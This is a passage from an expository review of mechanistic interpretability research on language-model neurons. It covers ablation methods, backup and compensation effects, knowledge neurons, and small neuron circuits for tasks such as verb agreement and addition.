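They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the model towards or away from guessing common words. For both kinds of neuron, a list of promoted tokens would be misleading, because the neurons adjust the whole set of probabilities. The J-lens doesn't help in the last layer, where it gives the same reading as vocabulary projection.

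### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Melander and colleagues combine the two sides in a method called CODEC (short for "contribution decomposition"). Instead of asking which neurons tend to be on together, it asks which ones tend to affect the output together. They tested it mainly on ResNet-50, in three steps:

1. For each of 50,000 photographs, calculate how much each filter contributed to the score of the network's top answer.
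2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each photograph's list of contributions as a sum of a few groups of filters.
3. Do the same with the activations, for comparison.

They call the groups modes. Tigges and colleagues use the same word for something else, namely groups of firings of a single neuron.

For the first step, Melander and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which resembles attribution patching but averages the gradient over small steps from a baseline to the actual values. A contribution is always to a particular score, so a filter in ResNet-50 has a different contribution for each of the 1,000 classes. To make the calculation manageable, they kept only the contribution to the top answer's score.

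In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than activations were, so many filters were on but contributed little to the answer. Contributions can also be positive or negative, while ReLU activations are never negative and so can't show whether a filter pushed towards the answer or against it. In early layers, filters that pushed strongly towards the answer in some parts of a picture tended to push strongly against it in others. This link weakened in later layers.

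The modes found from contributions also matched the image classes better than those found from activations, especially in the middle layers. For the black widow spider class, removing the 2% of filters with the largest weights in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy and largely preserved accuracy on other classes. Across all classes, disabling a class required removing fewer filters when they were chosen by contribution than by activation.

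Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. CODEC measures contributions to the network's own top answer, which is usually the right class, so it gets information about the class even though it receives no labels. Activations are not measured relative to any answer. The modes also use only positive contributions, so they leave out filters that help by counting against an answer, as h3 does when it turns a "yes" into a "no".

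Melander and colleagues got similar but weaker results with a vision transformer, and they have done little with language models so far. They also applied CODEC to small networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had found that hidden units in such networks closely match recordings from real cells that were not used in training. In these networks, an output cell responded to different features from moment to moment, depending on which groups of hidden units were driving it. A fixed description of what turns that cell on would therefore be incomplete, even as an account of its inputs alone.

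## Does switching a neuron off show that it caused the output?

Later layers of a language model may amplify or cancel what a neuron adds to the residual stream, or not use it at all. To find out whether an output depends on a neuron, researchers change the neuron's activation, rerun the rest of the model and compare the outputs. An on/off label describes only the original run, so it can't replace this test.

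Switching a neuron off may leave the output unchanged even if the neuron helped cause it. Switching it off can also change the output for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's usual role.

### Ways to change an activation

Researchers switch a neuron off by replacing its activation with another number, a method called ablation. The choice of number determines what the test measures.

| Method | Replacement | Question | Example from the small network |
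|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | Does the answer need what the neuron adds? | h1 on (2, 1.5): the score falls from 2.15 to 0.15, a "no" |
| Mean ablation | the neuron's average over many inputs | Does the answer need the neuron to differ from its usual value? | h1 on (2, 1.5), with an average of 1: the score stays at 2.15, a "yes" |
| Resample ablation | its value on randomly chosen other inputs | Does the answer need a value that fits this input? | h1 at 0, 0.5 and 3: scores of 0.15, 1.15 and 6.15, so one "no" and two "yes" |
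| Activation patching | its value on one chosen input | Does the neuron explain why two inputs get different answers? | h3 copied from (3, 3) into (2, 1.5): the score falls to −3.85, a "no" |
| Forced activation | a value the researcher picks | Is turning the neuron on enough to change the answer? | h1 set to 1 on (0, 1): the score rises from 0.1 to 2.1, a "yes" |

Zero and mean ablation give different results for h1 because it adds 2 points here but would add the same 2 points on an average input. Its contribution depended on the baseline for the same reason.

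Removing a neuron tests whether it is necessary for an answer, and forcing it on tests whether it is sufficient. Both results depend on the other neurons. Setting h1 to 1 produces a "yes" on (0, 1), but on (0, 5) h3 is also on, and the score rises only from −2.5 to −0.5, which is too low for a "yes".

### Values that a neuron never takes

Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 6. Setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Replacing an activation with its average can cause the same problem. For example, a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 1, which it never outputs.

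Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose replacing a neuron's activation with the value it takes most often, which they call its peak. They tested this on units inside attention, not on MLP neurons. The table shows the percentage of top predictions that were right in four models after they replaced the activations of a random half of these units. They got the resampled values by running the models on random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels.

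| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa (fills in hidden words) | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| Vision transformer | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Mistral lost half of its attention units in every case, yet its accuracy ranged from 51% down to 18% depending on what replaced their values. Much of the damage from resampling must therefore come from the replacement values rather than the loss of the original ones. This was a harsh form of resampling, since researchers usually copy values from a similar prompt. Accuracy differed little between peak, mean and zero replacement, as we would expect for units whose activations are mostly centred on zero.

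Setting units to their averages can also do more harm than setting them to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using an image classifier with ReLU, where units often output zero but may rarely output their average.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less when researchers remove many neurons selected for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods on such groups and found that the accuracy losses they caused correlated at 0.80 or higher.

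### When either of two neurons is enough

Suppose neurons p and q both have an activation of 1, and the network answers "yes" if their sum is high enough.

| Rule for "yes" | Both on | p removed | q removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum above 0.5 (either is enough) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sum above 1.5 (both needed) | yes | no | no | no |

Under the first rule, neither neuron seems to matter when removed alone, although together they are the whole reason for the "yes". Under the second, each neuron seems to account for the entire answer. The effects of removing each neuron alone therefore don't have to add up to the effect of removing both.

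We could detect when one neuron backs up another by removing neurons in pairs, but Llama 3.1 8B has more than 100 billion pairs. Testing pairs could also miss groups of three or more neurons that back each other up.

A single neuron's effect may also be too small to measure reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by their causal importance to reasoning twice, each time on a different half of its examples. The two sets of scores hardly agreed for single neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.059, but the correlation rose to 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. A ranking of single neurons by their average effect on reasoning could therefore be mostly noise. These scores summarise many examples, so one of those neurons could still determine a particular answer.

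### When later layers compensate

Even without an exact backup, a model can partly make up for a loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In *The Hydra Effect*, they replaced the output of one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, using that layer's outputs on other prompts. They distinguished two effects on the logit of the model's top answer:

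- The direct effect is how much the logit would change if all later layers kept their original outputs.
- The total effect is how much it changes once the later layers respond.

Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the logit for "baseball" after the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Removing that layer's output has a direct effect of −10 on the logit. If later layers respond by adding 7 more than before, the total effect is only −3.

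McGrath and colleagues found roughly this on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off, so the compensation didn't come from training with missing parts.

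Some compensation may be a by-product of how layers normally interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model. Removing a contribution therefore also removes the correction it would have received.

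Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts a model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that this boost may have a separate cause. They found no such pattern of corrections in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the amount of compensation may vary between models.

Both studies changed whole layers, and later layers may respond much less to the loss of one neuron. But a small total effect is still weak evidence that a neuron did nothing in the intact model. To measure the direct effect, researchers can hold later steps at their original values. Stolfo and colleagues tested entropy neurons this way, holding the rescaling step fixed.

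### Specific roles and general damage

A large effect can also mislead. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling as few as three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model can raise its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in that model, so it must include far more than the units in MLP blocks. Someone who tested only one skill after such a change, such as grammar or arithmetic, might wrongly conclude that the three neurons handle that skill in particular.

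Researchers guard against this with controls, which means removing other neurons for comparison. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) used several when it studied "keystone" neurons, whose removal makes a model collapse:

- It removed equal numbers of random neurons from each type of component, in case the location explained the damage.
- It removed the neurons with the largest weights. This hurt performance but didn't cause a complete collapse.
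- It removed more and more random neurons to see how many it took to do comparable damage.
- It replaced activations with an average or with a value from the start of the response, in case setting them to zero was the problem.

These controls help show that the chosen neurons are unusually important. To show that the neurons have a specific role, researchers also have to check what the model can still do without them. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons that it had linked to grammar, about 1.1% of the total. The predicted next word changed its grammatical category 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% after disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer. However, disabling neurons that the model needs to work at all would also change the category often, since a broken model often predicts a different kind of word.

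*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ran the further check in six models. For each of 46 tasks, it removed the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important to that task and tested the models on the other tasks. Removing neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. When neurons for physical reasoning were removed instead, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. General damage to the models can't easily explain both results.

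Specificity can also depend on the measure. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* removed neurons that were more active on story-like texts. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this raised the loss more on texts that were more story-like, with a correlation of 0.65 in both models and close to zero for random neurons. But when the models had to choose the right ending for an English story, removing these neurons did only slightly more harm than removing random ones in Gemma, and no more in Llama. According to the paper, the random neurons matched the chosen ones in number but not in layer or in how much they contributed.

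### Selective neurons and important neurons

Many descriptions of neurons assume that one which fires for a single kind of input must be important for recognising it. Morcos and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. For each unit, they calculated its average activation on every class and compared the highest average with the average over all other classes:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

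A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that averages 0.003 and 0.001 has the same selectivity, because the formula doesn't account for the size of the activations. It also leaves out the output weights, so we have no strong reason to expect selectivity to predict a unit's effect on the output.

Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit and compared its selectivity with the resulting rise in loss. On MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and in later layers selectivity and the rise in loss were unrelated. They suggested that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

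Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed one unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

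Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall damage from removing it, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class fairly well. The worst of 365 results will always show some loss, but chance wouldn't explain why removing the bed unit mostly hurt places with beds. Removing the five most informative units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

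Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then asked whether networks need selective units at all. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they added a penalty during training that discouraged selectivity. Removing units after training wouldn't answer the question, because the rest of the network has already learned to work with them. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by 60% without losing accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another network, trained on small photographs in many classes, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

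This is consistent with the result about beds, because a network can rely on a selective unit it happened to learn even if a different network could do the same job without one. To explain a network's decision, we need to know what that network uses.

Language models show a similar gap between firing and effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by how strongly they fired for a language and by an estimate of how much they affected the loss, and the two rankings differed. Removing the neurons with the largest estimated effects for Chinese harmed Chinese specifically in all 17 models, but removing those for English had no clearly specific effect in 12 of the 17. The paper concludes that which language seems to have its own neurons depends partly on how researchers define importance.

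*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons that respond to parts of an event, such as who acted, when and where, and found that the effect depended on the part. Removing "time" neurons lowered scores on time by 2.4 to 4.9% in models of every size. Removing "location" neurons did almost nothing. Removing "agent" neurons hurt the two smaller models but improved the two larger ones, by 14.4% in one case. The paper trained each model further after the removal, so these numbers measure what the model could not easily relearn, which may be less than what it originally used.

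### Knowledge neurons

The best-known causal claim about single neurons in language models is that a few of them express a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each of 27,738 facts, they looked for the responsible neurons in three steps:

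1. Write several differently worded prompts for the fact.
2. For each prompt, score every neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its actual value and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer.
3. Keep neurons with a high score on most of the prompts.

This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also chose neurons by how strongly they fired. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it slightly. Strong firing was therefore almost useless for finding neurons that affected the answer.

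The comparison favours their method, though. By basic calculus, the score in step 2 equals the result of a zero ablation:

score = probability with the neuron as it is − probability with that neuron at zero

Dai and colleagues thus chose neurons that should lower the probability when set to zero, then confirmed that setting them to zero lowered it. The size of the effect is informative, but we would expect some effect even if the neurons had nothing to do with storing facts. A score based on zero ablation also shares the weaknesses of zero ablation. For example, it can miss a neuron if other parts of the model take over its role when it is set to zero.

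A 29% reduction also leaves most answers unchanged. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.8, the reduced probability would be about 0.57, still more than any other word could have. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this one of their main objections in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons changed a model's answer to the intended one in only 1.7 to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the facts.

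Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, along with "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. But this and similar changes reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons hold patterns in how words occur together, which they don't consider knowledge.

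Their evidence shows that these neurons rarely determine an answer alone. It is weaker on where the rest of the information is, because other neurons may carry the same fact and later layers may compensate. Shone and Dunlap similarly had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that the method finds neurons with a general function. It applied the method to the last layer of a language model on 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, which we wouldn't expect if each neuron were specific to one fact. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper argues that this happens because these neurons make common words such as "the" more likely, while the facts come through attention.

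That rise is puzzling because removing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The neurons may have a different effect when removed together, or the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores. The finding also may not apply to BERT, where Dai and colleagues found that different kinds of facts shared almost no knowledge neurons. But the third step of their method wouldn't filter out general-purpose neurons, since a neuron that affects every prompt also affects every rewording of one fact.

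### Finding a fact and changing it

If researchers knew where a model stored a fact, we might expect that to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using whole MLP blocks instead of single neurons. To locate each of 652 facts in the model GPT-J, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

1. Add random noise to the words that name the subject. In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001.
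2. Restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks.
3. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

They then edited the weights of one MLP block so that the model would give a new, false answer, and repeated this at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there.

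Edits worked well at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit, including one that closely matched the tracing procedure. Tracing did help predict the success of that kind of edit, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

In the small network, the "yes" on (2, 1.5) comes almost entirely from h1, but setting h3 to 1 reverses it. A successful edit therefore shows that we can control an answer from a certain place in the network, but the original answer may have come from somewhere else.

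## How few neurons can carry one behaviour?

Removing neurons one at a time can make each look unimportant, as with neurons p and q, either of which was enough for a "yes". Researchers therefore also look for circuits, which are sets of neurons, and the connections between them, that produce a behaviour together. If a circuit is small enough, a person can work out what each neuron adds.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

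In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was whether verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They found each circuit in four steps:

1. Express the behaviour as one number, such as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".
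2. Pair each text with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse.
3. Give each neuron an attribution score at each token, much as in attribution patching: the difference between its activations on the two texts, times an estimated gradient.
4. Average the scores over 300 pairs and keep the highest-scoring neurons.

The scores are only estimates, so the researchers then tested each circuit by mean ablation. They calculated two measures from the logit difference:

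faithfulness = (circuit kept, others ablated − all ablated) / (intact model − all ablated)

completeness = (circuit ablated, others kept − all ablated) / (intact model − all ablated)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If it is 3.65 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 0.9. If it is 0.85 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

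We need to measure both faithfulness and completeness because a faithful circuit can still leave out a backup. If either neuron p or neuron q is enough to produce a "yes", then p alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. But its completeness is 1, the worst value, because q still produces the "yes" after p is removed.

Neither measure tests attention, which keeps running while the MLP neurons are ablated and may do part of the work.

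### About a hundred neurons for agreement

Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the form of the verb, and about 200, less than 0.05% of the model's neurons, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were about the same size, and two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

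The neurons also made some sense individually. In a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the neurons that mattered at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. One fired on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons that mattered just before the verb were in the last layers and tracked which verb form should come next.

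### Why earlier studies ruled neurons out

Earlier comparisons found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. But many of them measured the MLP block's output vector and treated each of its entries as a neuron. A real neuron's output spreads over all 4,096 entries, so when one neuron fires, thousands of entries change slightly and a one-neuron circuit appears to contain thousands of neurons.

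When Arora and colleagues measured activations inside the block instead of its output, the circuits they found were about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align useful properties with single neurons. No similar function acts on each entry of the output.

Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better attribution method, RelP. It needs one pass through the model, whereas the usual method, Integrated Gradients, needed ten and can be noisy in deep networks. RelP holds some parts of the calculation fixed at their values for the current text, including the attention weights and the sigmoid inside SiLU, so the remaining calculation is nearly linear.

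The exception is the multiplication inside a gated neuron, where RelP halves the gradient. Without the halving, each of the neuron's two weighted sums would be credited with the whole product. For the earlier SwiGLU neuron with an activation of 5.28, the credit would then total 10.56.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, re-examined another result that had counted against neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders, which are models built to replace MLP blocks, did so better than the most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. But after they trained a simple linear correction for the neurons' combined output, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did.

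They also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. In the later layers of several models, these features produced about half of all feature activations. Transcoders still had some advantages. In diagrams of how an output arises, one family of transcoders accounted for more of the model's calculation than the same number of neurons did.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind these steps in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers.

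They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's researchers had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons.

Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

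This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that 23 neurons carry the behaviour. The researchers chose the 23 by hand for their readable descriptions, and steering those neurons doesn't show that they could produce "Austin" without the other 234. They had also left out 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit, because these were always active and didn't seem specific to any task. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

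### Letting the groups emerge from text

People usually choose the task before they look for a circuit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from the neurons instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million pieces of text from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematics pages, and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together:

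1. For each text, score every neuron at the last token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability. Ignore the sign, and keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a standard clustering method to divide the network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons, called communities.
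4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which made the lists for more than 20% of texts.

They tested the communities on another 10 million texts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's predictions before and after:

KL = sum over all tokens of p · ln(p / q)

Here, p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. The KL divergence is 0 if no probabilities change. If the probabilities of the only two possible tokens go from 75% and 25% to 60% and 40%, it is about 0.05. If a token's probability falls from 100% to 0.7%, it is about 5.

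A community passed on a text if it met three conditions in the layers under test:

- Removing the community gave a KL divergence of at least 0.7, so it was necessary.
- Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gave at most 0.2, so the community was sufficient.
- Removing the community and the other neurons together gave at least 0.7. Without this check, any group would look sufficient in layers that didn't matter.

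### Six neurons for "an"

One community of neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, on 8,000 texts ending in "an".

| Change in those six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
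| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons made almost no difference. Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers accounted for nearly all of what those layers contribute to the prediction. But the model's 26 other layers and its attention ran as usual, and the changes affected only the last token. The ten neurons could not have produced "essential" after "Diagnostic services play an" without the rest of the model.

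Removing just the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers. Perhaps the other neurons push towards words that don't fit after "an" unless the six counteract them.

Shilov and colleagues also tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 texts. Keeping only the strongest, in layer 14, preserved most of the group's effect, with an average KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 4.56 when they kept none. Yet removing any one neuron from the full group, even the strongest, made little difference because the other five made up for it.

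Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

| What the community does | Neurons | Text | Top prediction | With the community removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Copies a name | 7 | a warning about a file called Delta.exe | Delta | location |
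| Multiplies | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Adds | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, had already found a group of neurons for addition in the same model. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Because months repeat every 12, it could in principle have counted around a circle instead.

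To find where this happens, they searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that holds the answer. They tested these directions by copying the values along them from one prompt to another. When they copied the values for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Layer 18 had 28 neurons whose output vectors lay largely along these directions. Nearly all the neurons the same method found for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

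When the researchers set the 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept only these neurons and set the other 14,308 in the layer to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the new errors came when both numbers were large, so the group probably lacks a few neurons that the model uses to add large numbers.

The neurons in the group represent the sum only jointly. They form clusters whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum grows. For a sum of 14, one cluster indicates that the sum is even, another that it is 4 more than a multiple of 5, and another that it ends in 4, which together narrow down the answer. Removing just the two neurons for odd and even shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, such as 13 and 15.

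Shilov and colleagues used the 28 neurons to check their own scoring method. The 40 neurons it ranked highest in that layer included 17 of the 28 on addition problems, and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays. The two methods therefore agree well but not completely on which neurons belong to the group.

Arora and colleagues also found neurons that contribute only when a sum ends in a particular digit. The descriptions of these neurons in Choi and colleagues' collection don't mention this. For example, the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 was about years in texts on presidents and history.

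### Do different kinds of agreement share neurons?

If a model has a general mechanism for grammatical agreement, "she walks", "these books" and "Mary hurt herself" should all use some of the same units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues tested this in seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they selected the 1% of units whose activation sizes differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. The units were entries in the residual stream, so the results may not hold for MLP neurons.

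Different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of these units. Agreement and other grammatical patterns shared only 6 to 8%, and two random sets of the same size would share about 1%. But when the researchers replaced words in correct sentences to change only the meaning, the units that responded had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything unexpected in a sentence.

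Setting a pattern's top 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. In one model the drop was below 1%, and in another it was 21%. The top 1% is about 700 to 1,300 units, depending on the model, so the models usually kept most of their grammatical ability even with hundreds of units set to zero.

### Behaviours that resist small groups

Most successes so far are on narrow, common tasks with one clearly right answer. Shilov and colleagues found a community of neurons that passed all three tests in at least one layer for only 10.3% of the texts they tried. They found an explanation covering at least 12 layers for 3.3%. When they shuffled neurons between communities, about 3% of texts still had a passing group in at least one layer, so some of the 10.3% may be due to chance.

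Fixed phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of the communities that Shilov and colleagues classified, while recalling facts, copying and calculating made up about 4%. They suggest that a model may have a small group of neurons dedicated to a function it uses often and must get exactly right. They didn't test this, and their method also finds common behaviours more easily.

Coverage is also low because the method looks only at the last token and lets each neuron belong to only one community at each level of clustering. Some behaviours may depend on small groups of neurons that the method can't find. Others probably need many neurons, as facts often do. General text can require tens of thousands of neurons per token.

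Activation size alone was almost no help in finding these groups. In a smaller comparison, scoring neurons by activation times gradient produced groups that covered 9.9% of texts. Groups found by activation size alone covered 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups did.

Single neurons also rarely detect particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 such phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. The same was true of the best neuron for almost no phrases in ordinary models, but for 20% of phrases in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons.

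### Features made from groups of neurons

A phrase or topic without a neuron of its own may still have a characteristic combination of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for these combinations by splitting a table of activations into two smaller tables:

activations ≈ Z × Y

The original table has a row for each neuron in a layer and a column for each token. Each column of Z describes a feature as a weighted group of neurons, with all but the largest weights set to zero. Y gives the strength of each feature at each token. These strengths can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. Y also shows which tokens each feature came from, which makes the feature easier to label.

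Features for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed it. When Shafran and colleagues applied the method again to the features, they got broader ones. For example, the features for JavaScript and Python combined into one for programming.

To test whether the features affect what a model writes, the researchers strengthened one feature at a time and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the resulting text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The neuron groups scored higher than both sparse autoencoder features and directions calculated from labelled examples. These scores reflect each feature's best setting, because the researchers kept only its best result over seven strengths and both signs.

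In this approach, a neuron can belong to several features, and someone explaining an output would list a few groups of neurons instead of hundreds of individual ones.

### Does a circuit hold on other prompts?

Arora and colleagues tested their agreement circuits on 40 new pairs, but these followed the same four sentence patterns as the pairs used to find the circuits. Studies of larger units (connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks) suggest that changing the pattern can matter a great deal.

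In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that sentence patterns for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits in GPT-2 Small shared almost no connections. They doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

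Other circuits have been more stable when the input changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit that works with new subjects and verbs and after most changes to the sentence, but not when an extra adverb is added before the verb. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of examples did.

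The 28 addition neurons also mattered in prompts with new wording. Shilov and colleagues tested the "an" group of neurons on varied texts they hadn't chosen to suit it.

Sometimes a model doesn't use the same circuit when a problem's format changes because it can't solve the problem in the new format. According to *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), when a model doesn't use its circuit for numerical sums on problems written in words, it almost always gets those problems wrong. Using the circuit doesn't guarantee a right answer.

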